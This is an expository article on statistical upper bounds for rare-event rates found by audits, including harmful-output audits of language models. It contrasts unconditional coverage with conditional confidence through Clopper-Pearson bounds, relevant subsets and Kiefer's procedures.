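# Conditional and unconditional confidence statements about rare-event rates in audits

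## What does a 95% upper bound on a rare rate promise?

An audit estimates how often a harmful event occurs by checking a sample of cases instead of the whole population. The auditor draws n cases, counts the x cases that show the event, and uses these numbers to work out how high the event's rate could be. The rate is the probability that one case drawn from the audited population shows the event. For rare events, the auditor usually reports an upper bound, which is the largest rate the audit does not rule out, and a confidence level, most often 95%. That percentage describes the method that produced the bound. It may not describe a particular bound as well, so statisticians distinguish unconditional from conditional confidence statements.

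Such counts arise in several fields. An accountant who cannot check every order or invoice tests some of them. The textbook chapter *Audit Sampling* calls this statistical sampling only if probability theory, rather than the auditor's professional judgement, governs both the selection of the sample and the conclusion about the population. In drug safety, a company gives a new product to a limited number of people and counts the serious adverse reactions. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the US drug regulator, the FDA, generally recommends 1,500 people for drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. It expects some risks to appear only after approval, when far more people take the drug. With AI systems, the cases are outputs, and a judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) decides whether each one is harmful. Human raters for *PresenceBench*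 (2026), a test of how language models adapt to the state of the user, found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.61%. Rates can also be much lower. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes queries to which a model gives a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples.

### The binomial model and its Poisson approximation

If each of n cases independently has the same probability p of showing the harmful event, the number of harmful cases follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k harmful cases is C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of n. For a clean audit, in which the auditor counted no harmful events, this probability is (1 − p)^n.

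Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, tests them on the eight studs that held the Space Shuttle's boosters to the launch platform, which sometimes hung up instead of dropping away cleanly at lift-off. In 114 launches, 25 of the 912 studs hung up. If hang-ups were independent and equally likely, about 91.3 launches should have had none, 20.6 one and 2.0 two. The actual counts were 91, 21 and 2. Few audits of language models can offer such a reassuring check. If 3,000 prompts are 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten, the auditor effectively has 300 cases.

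When p is small, the Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well, and it is easier to use because it depends only on the expected count λ = np. The probability of k events becomes e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, and that of a clean audit e^(−λ). The approximation is good for any n as long as p is small, because the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event differ by at most p, a result that Scholz cites. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the error is therefore at most 0.001. The approximation also works when cases have unequal probabilities, provided that all of them are small. In that case λ is the sum of those probabilities, and a bound on λ/n is a bound on their average.

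### The exact bound and the rule of three

The standard upper bound goes back to Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. To find it, the auditor takes each conceivable rate in turn and asks how probable a count of x or fewer would be if that rate were the true one. The higher the rate, the smaller this probability. The auditor rules out the rates that make it less than 5%, and the upper bound is the rate at which it equals 5%:

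P(count ≤ x, if the rate is the upper bound) = 0.05

For most values of x the equation has no tidy solution, but software returns the answer directly, as the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. For a clean audit the algebra is short. A count of zero has probability (1 − p)^n, so the bound solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is very nearly 3/n when n is about 100 or more. This approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, or have yet to meet a disastrous complication themselves. The rule also agrees with the guideline on the size of safety trials from the ICH, the international conference that harmonises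 drug approval requirements. The guideline states that 100 patients followed for a year without a serious adverse reaction give reasonable assurance that the yearly incidence is no greater than 3%.

If a judge finds no harmful outputs in an audit of 3,000 from a language model, the exact 95% upper bound on the harmful rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or 0.0998%. The rule of three gives 0.1%, or one output in a thousand. Using Poisson probabilities in the same equation gives the bounds for an audit that finds only a few harmful outputs.

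| Harmful outputs counted | Upper bound, any large n | Upper bound, n = 3,000 | Simple proportion x/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.100% | 0 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.158% | 0.033% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.210% | 0.067% |

A single harmful output thus raises the bound by more than half. The lowest bound an audit of 3,000 cases can produce is 0.0998%, however safe the model. An auditor who needs to show a rate below 0.1% must plan for about 3,000 cases and then, as Scholz puts it, "hope for the best". That hope is not always reasonable. The chance of finding no harmful outputs is only 22% if the true rate is 0.05%, half the target, and 74% if it is 0.01%.

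A small sample with no events is weak evidence that the rate is low. Scholz imagines an airline that has inspected five of its 200 aircraft for corrosion and found none. The 95% upper bound on the probability of finding corrosion in an aircraft is then about 45%.

Published bounds for the same count can differ because some authors compute a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. Bland's table in *Detecting a single event* lists 0.37% for 1,000 cases without an event, where the rule of three gives 0.3%. The interval in *PresenceBench*, 1.94% to 6.10%, is also two-sided. Scholz sees little sense in using half of the permitted error for a lower limit when only high rates matter, and calculates that at a count of zero, a two-sided interval needs 23% more cases to reach the same upper limit than a one-sided bound does.

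The auditor has to choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before seeing the count. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, for some years made an exception to its two-sided method for certain results, but dropped it in 2007 because it broke the guarantee. Suppose an auditor uses two-sided 95% intervals but switches to the one-sided bound whenever the count is zero. If the true rate is just above 0.1% and n is 3,000, 5% of audits will find no harmful outputs, and their upper bound will be below the true rate. Another 1.2% will find eight or more, and their lower limit will be above the true rate. The intervals therefore contain the true rate about 93.8% of the time instead of 95%.

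### Coverage

That last calculation gives the method's coverage, which is the probability, for a given true rate, that the method yields a bound or interval containing that rate. We compute it by adding up the probabilities of all the possible audit counts whose bounds lie at or above the true rate. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, describe coverage as the long-run percentage of intervals that include the unknown rate. Clopper and Pearson had already defined their percentage this way, as the share of repeated samples in which the prediction is correct.

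Suppose the true rate is 0.12%, and 1,000 auditors each draw their own 3,000 outputs from the same model. About 27 of them will find nothing harmful and report an upper bound of 0.1%, which is too low. The other 973 or so will find at least one harmful output and report a bound of 0.158% or more, which is correct. Coverage at this rate is therefore 97.3%. That percentage does not apply to any single auditor's bound, which is either right or wrong, and nobody can tell which auditors are among the 27 without knowing the true rate.

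Coverage varies with the true rate in a sawtooth pattern. Below 0.0998% it is 100%, because no possible audit result gives a bound that low. Just above 0.0998% it is 95%, because the bound from a clean audit is now too low and 5% of audits are clean. As the rate rises further, clean audits become rarer and coverage climbs to 99.1%. Once the rate passes 0.158%, the bound from an audit with one harmful output is also too low, and coverage drops back to 95%. The bound is exact in the sense that 95% is the lowest point of this sawtooth. Scholz checked the pattern by simulating 1,000 audits of 100 cases at each of several rates. With 100 cases, the smallest possible bound is 2.951%. The bound fell below the true rate in none of the audits at a rate of 2.9%, in 3.8% of them at 3.0% (the theoretical figure is just under 5%), and in 1.7% at 4.0%.

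The 95% is therefore a minimum that holds whatever the true rate is. Auditors do not need to know the rate, nor do they need a prior opinion about it, as they would for a Bayesian bound. The guarantee applies to the method over repeated audits, not to the reliability of any particular result.

### Why the plus-or-minus formula fails at zero

Most people first learn a different interval, the simple proportion x/n plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, √[(x/n)(1 − x/n)/n]. For a 95% interval, the multiple is 1.96. This method assumes that the proportion roughly follows a normal distribution from sample to sample.

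When the count is zero, the observed proportion and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. An auditor who applied the formula to the clean audit of 3,000 outputs would conclude with 95% confidence that harmful outputs are impossible, and would conclude the same from a clean audit of ten. The formula also fails when one of the 3,000 outputs is harmful. Its one-sided version (multiple 1.645) then gives an upper bound of 0.088%, which is lower than the exact bound for an audit of the same size that found no harmful outputs. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) advises clinicians to use the exact binomial calculation when the count is zero or a few, because the approximate methods cannot be applied at zero and are neither appropriate nor accurate at a few.

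This greatly reduces coverage when events are rare. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and a sample of about 600, McGrath and Burke find that the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate 45% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it does so 5.8% of the time. These are almost exactly the probabilities that 600 cases contain at least one event, so nearly every failure is an audit that found no events and whose interval collapsed. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) points out that, for any fixed sample size, coverage tends to zero as the true rate does.

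Larger samples help less than one would expect. At a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues find coverage of 94.5% with 591 cases and 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from audits that count one event. With 591 cases their upper limit is 0.5006%, just high enough to include the true rate, but with 592 it is 0.4997%, so all of these audits miss it.

Some auditors avoid an estimate of zero by assuming that the next case would have been harmful, which gives a rate of 1/(n + 1), or 0.033% for the clean audit of 3,000 cases. Scholz considers this not unreasonable as an estimate, but as an upper bound its confidence level is only about 63%.

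Better approximations exist, but statisticians disagree about whether to use them. Brown and colleagues want coverage to be close to 95%, even if it is sometimes slightly lower, and recommend intervals, such as Wilson's, that are shorter than the exact one. To estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 40% of its value, McGrath and Burke need about 25,000 cases with Wilson's interval and 34,000 with the exact one. Scholz, who deals with accidents and dangerous defects, prefers the exact bound and treats its excess coverage as an additional precaution. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals. For upper bounds on rare harms, Scholz's choice seems better. The one-sided Wilson bound for a clean audit is about 2.7/n, or 0.090% for 3,000 outputs, and at true rates slightly above that figure its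 coverage is 93.3%. The shortfall is modest, but all the extra errors are clean audits whose bound is too low.

The coverage figures so far all average over every count the audit could have returned. This kind of guarantee is called unconditional confidence, and the auditor can state it before seeing any data. Conditional confidence is coverage computed only over the possible results that share a chosen feature with the observed result.

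## How can a valid 95% bound mislead once the count is known?

Before an audit, a 95% upper bound has at least a 95% chance of being right, meaning at or above the true rate. Once the auditor knows the count, the bound is a fixed number, and whether it is right depends only on the true rate. Given a clean audit, for example, the probability that the bound is right is either 0 or 1.

The clean audit of 3,000 outputs from a language model gave an upper bound of 0.0998%. This bound is right in every clean audit of that size if the model's true rate is at or below 0.0998%, and wrong in every one if the rate is higher, so no true rate makes it right in 95% of them.

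The 5% used to calculate the bound is the probability that a model with a rate of exactly 0.0998% has a clean audit. But readers usually want the probability that a model with a clean audit has a rate above 0.0998%. That probability cannot be calculated from the count alone, because it also depends on how common high rates are among the models that auditors test.

### How many clean audits are wrong

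This calculation is our own and uses invented rates. Auditors test 2,000 models, using 3,000 outputs from each. Half the models have a harmful rate of 1.2 per 1,000, and the other half 0.5 per 1,000. A model with the higher rate has a 2.7% chance of a clean audit, so about 27 of these models get one, and their bound is too low. A model with the lower rate has a 22.3% chance, so about 223 get one, and their bound is correct. All the other audits give bounds above both rates. About 27 of the 2,000 bounds are therefore wrong, or 1.4%. But all 27 come from the 250 clean audits, so about 11% of the bounds from clean audits are wrong.

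The proportions change with the mix of models:

| Models with the higher rate | Wrong bounds among all audits | Wrong bounds among clean audits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 52% |
| 100% | 2.7% | 100% |

The method keeps its promise in every row, since no mix of models can push the middle column above 5%. The right-hand column has no such ceiling. If w is the share of models with the higher rate, a their chance of a clean audit and b the chance for the other models, the share of clean audits with a wrong bound is

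wa / (wa + (1 − w)b)

Berger's *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism* (2023) derives the same formula for hypothesis tests. A clean audit is in effect a test that rejects the hypothesis "the rate is above 0.0998%", and b is the test's power, its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis. Berger considers tests that reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time, in a field where half of the hypotheses are true. If the power is 80%, 5.9% of the rejections are wrong. This rises to 9.1% when the power is 50%, and to 50% when the power is 5%.

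Audits for rare events tend to have low power, because even a fairly safe model often produces at least one harmful output among 3,000. If the safer half of the 2,000 models had a rate of 0.1 per 1,000 instead of 0.5, 74% of that half would have clean audits, and only 3.5% of all clean audits would have a wrong bound. So the share of clean audits with a wrong bound depends on how safe the safer models are, as well as on how many dangerous ones there are.

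### Audits that people see only when they are clean

A reader who received all 2,000 reports would have little reason to object to the stated 95% confidence. But suppose developers publish an audit only if it is clean, or a company releases a model only after a clean audit. The reader then sees only the 250 clean reports, and 27 of them (about 11%) are wrong, even though each states 95% confidence and every auditor did the calculation correctly.

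Repeated audits make this worse. Suppose each developer keeps drawing fresh samples of 3,000 from an unchanged model until one is clean, and publishes only that one. A model with the lower rate needs between four and five attempts on average, and a model with the higher rate needs about 37. If every developer persists, all 2,000 models eventually get a clean audit, and half of the published bounds are wrong.

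Berger offers a standard for judging such cases, the empirical frequentist principle. Over repeated practical use of a method, the average accuracy it achieves should be no lower than the average accuracy its users report, and ideally equal to it. These uses can involve different quantities, sample sizes and confidence levels. If a computer program reported 90% confidence on average but only 70% of its intervals contained the true value, Berger would call it very misleading, whether or not its method was Bayesian.

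Ordinary confidence intervals satisfy this principle. An interval's accuracy is 1 if it contains the true value and 0 if it does not. If coverage equals the stated confidence, the difference between stated confidence and accuracy has an expected value of zero in every problem, so its average tends to zero by the law of large numbers. If the stated confidence is only a minimum, as with the exact upper bound, the average accuracy can be higher than reported but not lower.

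The principle doesn't specify which uses to average over. Across all 2,000 audits, the reported confidence is 95% and 98.6% of the bounds are right, so the method passes. Across the 250 clean ones, the reported confidence is still 95% but only 89% of the bounds are right, so it fails. The 98.6% applies to a regulator who receives every audit, and the 89% to a customer who sees only the published ones. Berger accepts that a method can satisfy the principle and still be highly inadequate as a description of the data at hand.

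In *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets*, Casella recounts a dispute about this kind of selection. It concerned Scheffé's intervals, which researchers use to compare the averages of several groups. Many compute them only after a preliminary test has found some difference between the groups. In 1973 Olshen showed that among the cases that pass this test, the coverage of the intervals is never above the stated level. Scheffé objected, and the two exchanged replies in 1977.

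### The betting test

In the example, the bounds from clean audits failed too often only because of the mix of models. If the bounds for some group of results failed too often whatever the true rates were, the method itself would be at fault. Statisticians have a formal test for this.

This criticism began with Ronald Fisher, who held that a probability statement is sound only if nobody can recognise, from the data, a subset of cases to which a different probability applies. He used this idea to criticise Welch's method for comparing the averages of two populations whose variances may differ. Fisher showed that when the two samples happen to have equal variances, Welch's test rejects a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate, whatever the populations are like. Casella notes that Fisher had a gift for choosing such subsets but left no general method for finding them.

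In 1959 Robert Buehler turned the idea into a game. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, retells it with an example from physics. Peter measures a quantity that cannot be negative, such as a mass, with an instrument whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. His 95% upper limit is the reading plus 1.64. Paula points out that if he is 95% confident, he should accept bets at odds of 19 to 1 that the limit is right. After each reading she may bet against him or decline, and she knows no more about the true value than he does.

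Paula bets only when the reading is below −1.64. Peter's upper limit is then negative, which is impossible for a mass, so she wins every time. She would also profit on average by betting whenever the reading is below zero, because she would win at least 10% of those bets and needs only 5% to break even. Peter's limits are still right in exactly 95% of all experiments.

Buehler's definitions compare the coverage on a subset of results with the stated confidence. The subset is semi-relevant if its coverage is above the stated confidence for every true value, or below it for every true value. It is relevant if the gap is also at least some fixed amount that is the same for every true value. Auditors should worry about negatively biased subsets, which have too little coverage. Being relevant is a much stricter condition than being recognisable. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) notes that anyone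 can pick out a subset after seeing the data, but to be relevant in the negative sense the same subset must have too little coverage whatever the truth is.

Robinson (1979), in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures*, gave the theory a systematic set of definitions. In Casella's account of it, Paula chooses a stake k between −1 and 1 after seeing the data. A positive stake is a bet that the interval is right, and a negative stake a bet that it is wrong. Write γ for the stated confidence, and let R equal 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 if it does not. A stake of 1 then earns R − γ. Paula has a winning strategy if, for some fixed ε above zero,

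E[(R − γ)k] ≥ ε E[|k|], for every true value

where E is the average over the data that could arise. The left side is her average profit and E[|k|] her average stake, so she must earn at least ε per unit staked, whatever the truth. If she stakes −1 on one subset of results and nothing elsewhere, the inequality reduces to Buehler's condition: coverage on that subset is at most γ − ε.

Debabrata Basu devised an example that shows why unconditional coverage needs some such check. A statistician wants to estimate an unknown quantity between 0 and 1, but ignores it and instead fixes any set B of possible values and draws a random number X between 0 and 1. If X is below 0.05, the statistician reports that the quantity lies in B. If X is above 0.95, the statistician reports that it lies outside B. Otherwise, the report is the whole range from 0 to 1, which is always correct. Each of the two narrow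 reports has a 5% chance of appearing, and exactly one of them is true, so the method is right 95% of the time for every value of the unknown quantity, even though it provides no information about that quantity.

Paula can exploit this method if she chooses her subset carefully. If she bets only when X is below 0.05, she loses every bet when the quantity lies in B. If she bets at both extremes, she wins half of her bets whatever the quantity is. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* reports a similar pattern for measurements that disagree to varying degrees. Subsets with only high or only low disagreement do not meet Buehler's condition throughout, but a subset that combines the two extremes can.

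Robinson found that the familiar *t* interval for an average has negatively biased semi-relevant subsets but no negatively biased relevant ones. He concluded that ruling out the semi-relevant ones is too strict a test, and that ruling out the relevant ones is about right. When a relevant subset does exist, a natural response is to report a separate confidence for each kind of result, a remedy Jack Kiefer developed.

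### Why the upper bound passes

The exact upper bound on a rare rate passes this test. A negatively biased relevant subset would be a set of counts on which coverage is below 95% by a fixed margin for every rate. But some rates are above zero and below the bound from a clean audit, such as 0.01% when n is 3,000. At that rate every count is possible, and every count gives a correct bound, because even the lowest bound is above 0.01%. Coverage is then 100% on any subset, so there is no negatively biased relevant subset, nor even a semi-relevant one. The proof assumes that the detector raises no false alarms, since with false alarms such a subset can exist.

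Paula therefore has no strategy against clean audits that makes money at all rates. In the example of the 2,000 models, she would profit by betting against every clean audit at 19 to 1, because she would win 11% of the bets. But she would lose money if fewer than about 30% of the models had the higher rate. The complaint about clean audits is about which models auditors test, and Paula needs to know something about those models before she can profit from such bets.

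Passing this test is a weaker recommendation than it sounds, however. In our one-sided variant of Basu's example, an auditor looks at no outputs and rolls a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, the auditor reports an upper bound of 100%, and on a 20, an upper bound of one in a billion. The method has 95% coverage for every rate above one in a billion and 100% for every rate below. The same proof shows that it has no negatively biased relevant subset, even though the low bound is worthless. Any method that always covers the smallest rates passes the test for the same reason.

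Cousins makes a related criticism of physicists who repaired Peter's limits by setting a floor under them. One repair treats every negative reading as zero, so the limit never falls below 1.64. True values below 1.64 then have 100% coverage, and the method formally escapes the criterion. Cousins argues that the underlying concern remains and that a careful adaptation of the test would probably expose it again. One could, for instance, test the audit bound only at rates above 0.0998%, where the bound from a clean audit is always too low. But an auditor who knew that the rate was above 0.0998% would not report that figure as an upper bound, so this version of the test assumes the answer.

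A more useful check comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. If the stated confidence is the posterior probability that the interval is right, and the prior is proper, meaning its total probability is 1, Paula has no winning strategy. For any given data, the price she pays equals the posterior probability that the interval is right, so her profit averaged over both the data and the prior is zero. If she had an advantage at every rate, that average would be positive. Casella traces this result to Pierce and Robinson. A full converse was still unproven when Casella wrote, but it seemed that a method leaves no relevant subsets only if it is Bayesian or a limit of Bayesian methods.

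This link means that 95% is about right for clean audits if all rates between 0 and 100% are equally common among the models. The share of clean audits whose bound is too low is then 0.05^((n+1)/n), or 5.0% when n is 3,000. For every other count the share is at most 5%. In the same population, nearly all of the die-rolling auditor's bounds of one in a billion would be wrong. In practice, rates only need to be spread evenly from zero to a few times 3/n, because a model with a higher rate, such as 1%, almost never has a clean audit. The 95% is too high if the models cluster just above the bound, and too low if most of them are far below it.

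### Can the 95% apply to a single bound?

Some statisticians think the stated confidence can apply to an observed interval under the right conditions. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, call confidence epistemic if a bettor can use it to price bets on an observed interval without being exposed to a Dutch Book, a set of bets that guarantees someone else a profit. In Buehler's game, Paula profits only over many rounds. Pawitan and colleagues add a betting market in which well-informed traders set prices, so anyone who offers a bad price loses money on a single bet.

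In one example, two draws are each equally likely to be one less than an unknown whole number, equal to it, or one more. The interval from the smaller draw to the larger contains the unknown number 7 times in 9, or 78% of the time. If the draws are 3 and 5, the number must be 4, so the interval is certain to contain it. If both draws are 3, the interval is the single value 3, which is correct only a third of the time. If someone will still pay about 78 cents for a bet that returns a dollar when the interval is correct, a trader can buy the bet in the market for about 33 cents, sell it to them, and keep about 44 cents without any risk.

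Pawitan and colleagues prove that confidence is epistemic if it has the correct coverage and uses all the information in the data. Their proof assumes a continuous statistic, but counts are discrete. They acknowledge that no interval for binomial counts can have exactly the stated coverage at every rate. They therefore use an approximation, the mid-P method, which includes only half the probability of the observed count. They find that its coverage fluctuates around 95% without a consistent bias, and that the fluctuations shrink as the sample grows. For rare events, a larger sample does not help if the expected count stays small. By our calculation, the one-sided mid-P bound after a clean audit is about 2.3/n, and its coverage just above that rate is 90% however large n is.

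The result is also of limited use to a reader of clean audits, because the traders in their market know the data and the probability model but nothing about which models auditors test. Traders who knew the mix in our example would price the bound from a clean audit at 89 cents, and they could profit by trading with anyone who priced it at 95.

Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, gives a different argument for using the stated confidence after seeing the data. Lee treats it as a forecast of whether the interval contains the true value, and compares forecasts under scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. If coverage is 95% for every true value, 95% is the best constant forecast, both before and after seeing the data. It scores better than asserting that the interval contains the true value, which amounts to a forecast of 100%.

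Lee illustrates the point with a street game. Each of three cups hides a range of dollar amounts, and one of the ranges contains a secret amount. The player chooses a cup, and the performer removes a losing cup from the other two and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three, and in Lee's analysis the chance is still two in three after the player sees the ranges under both remaining cups. A player who will say only that the cup either wins or does not has no reason to switch, and loses money on average. An auditor deciding whether to release a model also needs a probability to act on.

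According to Lee, a feature of the data should change the forecast only if coverage given that feature is the same for every true value. The distance between the draws in the two-draw example meets this condition. A count of zero does not, because coverage given a clean audit is 100% for low rates and 0% for high ones, so any adjustment helps for some rates and hurts for others. Suppose the auditor lowers the forecast for clean audits from 95% to 89%, and the penalty is the squared error. The penalty rises from 0.003 to 0.012 for a model with a rate of 0.5 per 1,000, and falls from 0.90 to 0.79 for a model with a rate of 1.2 per 1,000. Choosing between the two forecasts requires some knowledge of the mix of low-rate and high-rate models, and Lee advises staying at 95% without it.

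That advice applies only partly to audits, because Lee assumes coverage of exactly 95% everywhere. The audit bound's coverage is 97.3% at a rate of 1.2 per 1,000 and 100% at 0.5 per 1,000. Coverage across all audits is at least 95%, but 95% is not the best forecast at either rate, and coverage among clean audits alone can be lower.

In the companion paper *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee (2026) objects to the common teaching that no probability can apply to a finished interval. In Lee's example, a patient tests positive for flu. The test detects 75% of cases and gives a correct negative result to 98% of people without flu, and 10% of people in the area have it. The probability that the patient has flu is 81%, and no doctor would reject that figure on the grounds that the patient either has flu or does not. The comparison is a persuasive defence of using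 probabilities after the data are seen, but the 81% depends on the 10%. If only 1% of people had flu, the same positive result would mean a probability of 27%. For a clean audit, the figure corresponding to the 10% is the share of tested models with high rates, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

### Neyman's defence

Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, thought it a mistake to ask for the probability that a finished interval is right. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) gives the example of a government that wants to know an average over all the farms in the country. The sample of farms is random, but the average is a fixed number. The 95% probability applies to the formula for the limits before the data are collected. Substituting the observed limits may produce the statement that 5 lies between 1 and 3 with probability 0.95,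 which Neyman calls absurd. In an audit with a true rate of 0.12% and a computed bound of 0.0998%, the corresponding statement might be that 0.12% is at most 0.0998% with probability 0.95.

For Neyman, the long run consists of all the different problems to which people apply confidence intervals, in astronomy, road traffic, medicine and anything else, "without any restriction". If each interval has 95% coverage, about 95% of these statements will be true, even if no two of them concern the same quantity. He illustrated this with 100 simulated experiments in which the true value varied, using two kinds of 90% interval, and both were right in close to 90% of the experiments. He therefore considered it a misunderstanding to claim, as the usual objection does, that a long-run frequency is irrelevant to the audit that took place because nobody repeats the same audit thousands of times.

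For Neyman, such a guarantee is meant to govern action, so a rule for acting on data should rarely lead to error, whatever the facts turn out to be. This is a strong argument when applied to audits. Suppose a regulator allows the release of a model only after one clean audit of 3,000 outputs. Of the models whose rate is above 0.0998%, fewer than 5% will pass. The regulator can announce this limit before seeing any models, and developers cannot raise it by submitting worse ones. In the example of the 2,000 models, 2.7% of the more dangerous half pass. Nobody can promise a similar limit on the share of released models that are dangerous, which was 11% in the example but would be 52% if nine in ten of the models had the higher rate.

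Neyman's reading also explains why publishing only clean audits is misleading. The guarantee covers the systematic use of a method, so it does not extend to a selection of the results. The regulator's promise requires one audit per model and a record of every audit, including those that found harmful outputs. Under those rules, the promise holds for any mix of models.

The defence is less convincing for a person who has a single clean audit and has to decide whether to trust the model. Neyman's answer is to act as if the rate were below the bound, because that policy rarely fails. But this person may know that the audit would not have appeared unless it was clean, and the guarantee does not account for that. Casella also objects on practical grounds that users will draw conclusions about the particular interval they have, whatever statisticians tell them, so statisticians should make sure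 those conclusions have some validity too.

Neyman accepts prior distributions in some cases. He contrasts the survey of farms with a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients a year. The patients' true values have a distribution, and knowing it would make each patient's estimate more precise. He calls Herbert Robbins's empirical Bayes method, which estimates such a distribution from the measurements, a "brilliant idea". An organisation that audits many similar models is in the same position as the clinic. If it keeps all 2,000 reports, it knows that only 250 were clean and how many harmful outputs the others contained, and it can estimate the mix of rates from these counts. The difficulty, as Neyman also points out, is that the clinic sees only measurements with errors, never the true values. For rare events the measurements are especially crude, because models with quite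 different rates mostly produce the same few counts.

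## What is conditional confidence, and how is it computed?

Jack Kiefer, a statistician at Cornell University, worked out the theory of conditional confidence in 1976 and 1977. Like Neyman, he understood confidence as a long-run frequency. But in *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, Kiefer (1976) wanted the stated confidence to depend on how clear-cut the result was.

### Kiefer's procedure

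Before seeing any data, the auditor chooses a rule that turns each possible result into a conclusion, such as an upper bound. The auditor also divides the possible results into groups. Kiefer represents this division by a variable Z, whose value identifies the group. For each group, the auditor computes

Γ = P(the conclusion is correct, given Z)

which is the coverage among the results in that group. Once the data are in, the auditor finds the group that contains the actual result and reports the conclusion with that group's Γ.

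If all the results form a single group, Γ is the ordinary unconditional confidence, so Kiefer's theory includes Neyman's as a special case. With several groups, Γ differs between groups, but its average, weighted by how often each group occurs, is still the unconditional coverage. If an auditor uses such procedures for years on different problems, about 80% of the conclusions reported at 80% confidence will be correct, and about 99% of those reported at 99%.

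This interpretation is simplest when Γ is the same for every true value, which Kiefer considers convenient but not necessary. When Γ depends on the true value, the auditor can report its lowest value for the group. Brown (1978), in *A Contribution to Kiefer's Theory of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, calls this the guaranteed conditional confidence.

### Two observations, plus or minus 1

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, illustrate conditional confidence with two observations, each equally likely to be one more or one less than an unknown number. If the observations differ, the number must be halfway between them, so the statistician names the midpoint and is always right. If they agree, the number is either one above or one below their common value. The statistician names the value one below and is right half the time. The conditional confidence is therefore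 100% when the observations differ and 50% when they agree. Each case occurs half the time, so the unconditional confidence is 75%.

Kiefer's procedure groups results by whether the observations differ or agree, and reports 100% confidence when they differ and 50% when they agree. The 75% figure describes neither group. Berger and Wolpert concede that 75% is technically correct, but find it "rather silly" to report it after seeing which kind of result occurred.

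Berger measures the improvement by comparing each report with the ideal one, which would be 1 when the conclusion is right and 0 when it is wrong. A constant report of 0.75 misses by 0.25 three times in four and by 0.75 once in four, so its expected squared error is

¾ × 0.25² + ¼ × 0.75² = 3/16

The conditional report has zero error when the observations differ and an error of 0.5 when they agree, so its expected squared error is ½ × 0.5², or 2/16.

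The improvement is an instance of a general inequality that Sandved published in 1968. It concerns ancillary statistics, which are features of the data whose distribution does not depend on the unknown quantity. Whether the two observations agree is such a feature, because the chance is one half whatever the unknown number is. Wang (1999), in *Brown's Paradox in the Estimated Confidence Approach*, gives a one-line proof. Let I be 1 if the interval is right and 0 if it is wrong, let γ be its unconditional coverage, and let r(A) be its coverage given the ancillary statistic A. Then

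E(γ − I)² = E(γ − r(A))² + E(r(A) − I)²

The equation has no cross term because r(A) is the average of I among results with the same A, so I − r(A) averages zero among those results. The first term on the right is the variance of the conditional confidence across groups. It cannot be negative, so the conditional report never has a larger expected squared error than the unconditional one. In the example this term is 1/16, which is the whole improvement. Conditioning therefore helps most when coverage differs widely between groups, and does not help when coverage is the same in all of them.

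Sandved's inequality compares only these two reports. Wang shows that with six or more unknown means, a report that also uses the rest of the data can be better than either.

### Why the division must come first

In *Conditional Confidence Statements and Confidence Estimators*, a comment on Kiefer's theory, Brown (1977) argues that a frequentist procedure must be "anticipatory", meaning that the statistician must decide in advance what to report for every possible result. Some statisticians had thought this incompatible with letting the confidence depend on the data. Brown credits Kiefer with showing that the two are compatible, provided the groups are fixed from the outset.

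Suppose that a statistician in the plus-or-minus-1 example normally reports 75% confidence, but reports 100% when the observations differ. The higher figure is correct for those results, but the average reported confidence is now 87.5%, while the conclusions are still right only 75% of the time. To report 100% when the observations differ, the statistician must also commit to reporting 50% when they agree.

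Brown makes the same point about the *t* interval for an average. Its coverage is higher than stated when the sample mean is close to zero relative to the sample's standard deviation. To keep the overall guarantee, a statistician who quotes a higher confidence for such samples must also quote a lower confidence, or give a longer interval, for the others.

The plan must also include what the auditor will do after a weak result. In one of Brown's examples, a statistician takes 16 observations and states a conclusion only if its conditional confidence is high enough. Otherwise the statistician may continue sampling, so the frequencies to evaluate are those of the whole sequence. Likewise, an auditor who would draw another 3,000 outputs after an inconclusive audit has a two-stage procedure, even if the first stage turns out to be enough.

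### An audit whose size depends on a coin

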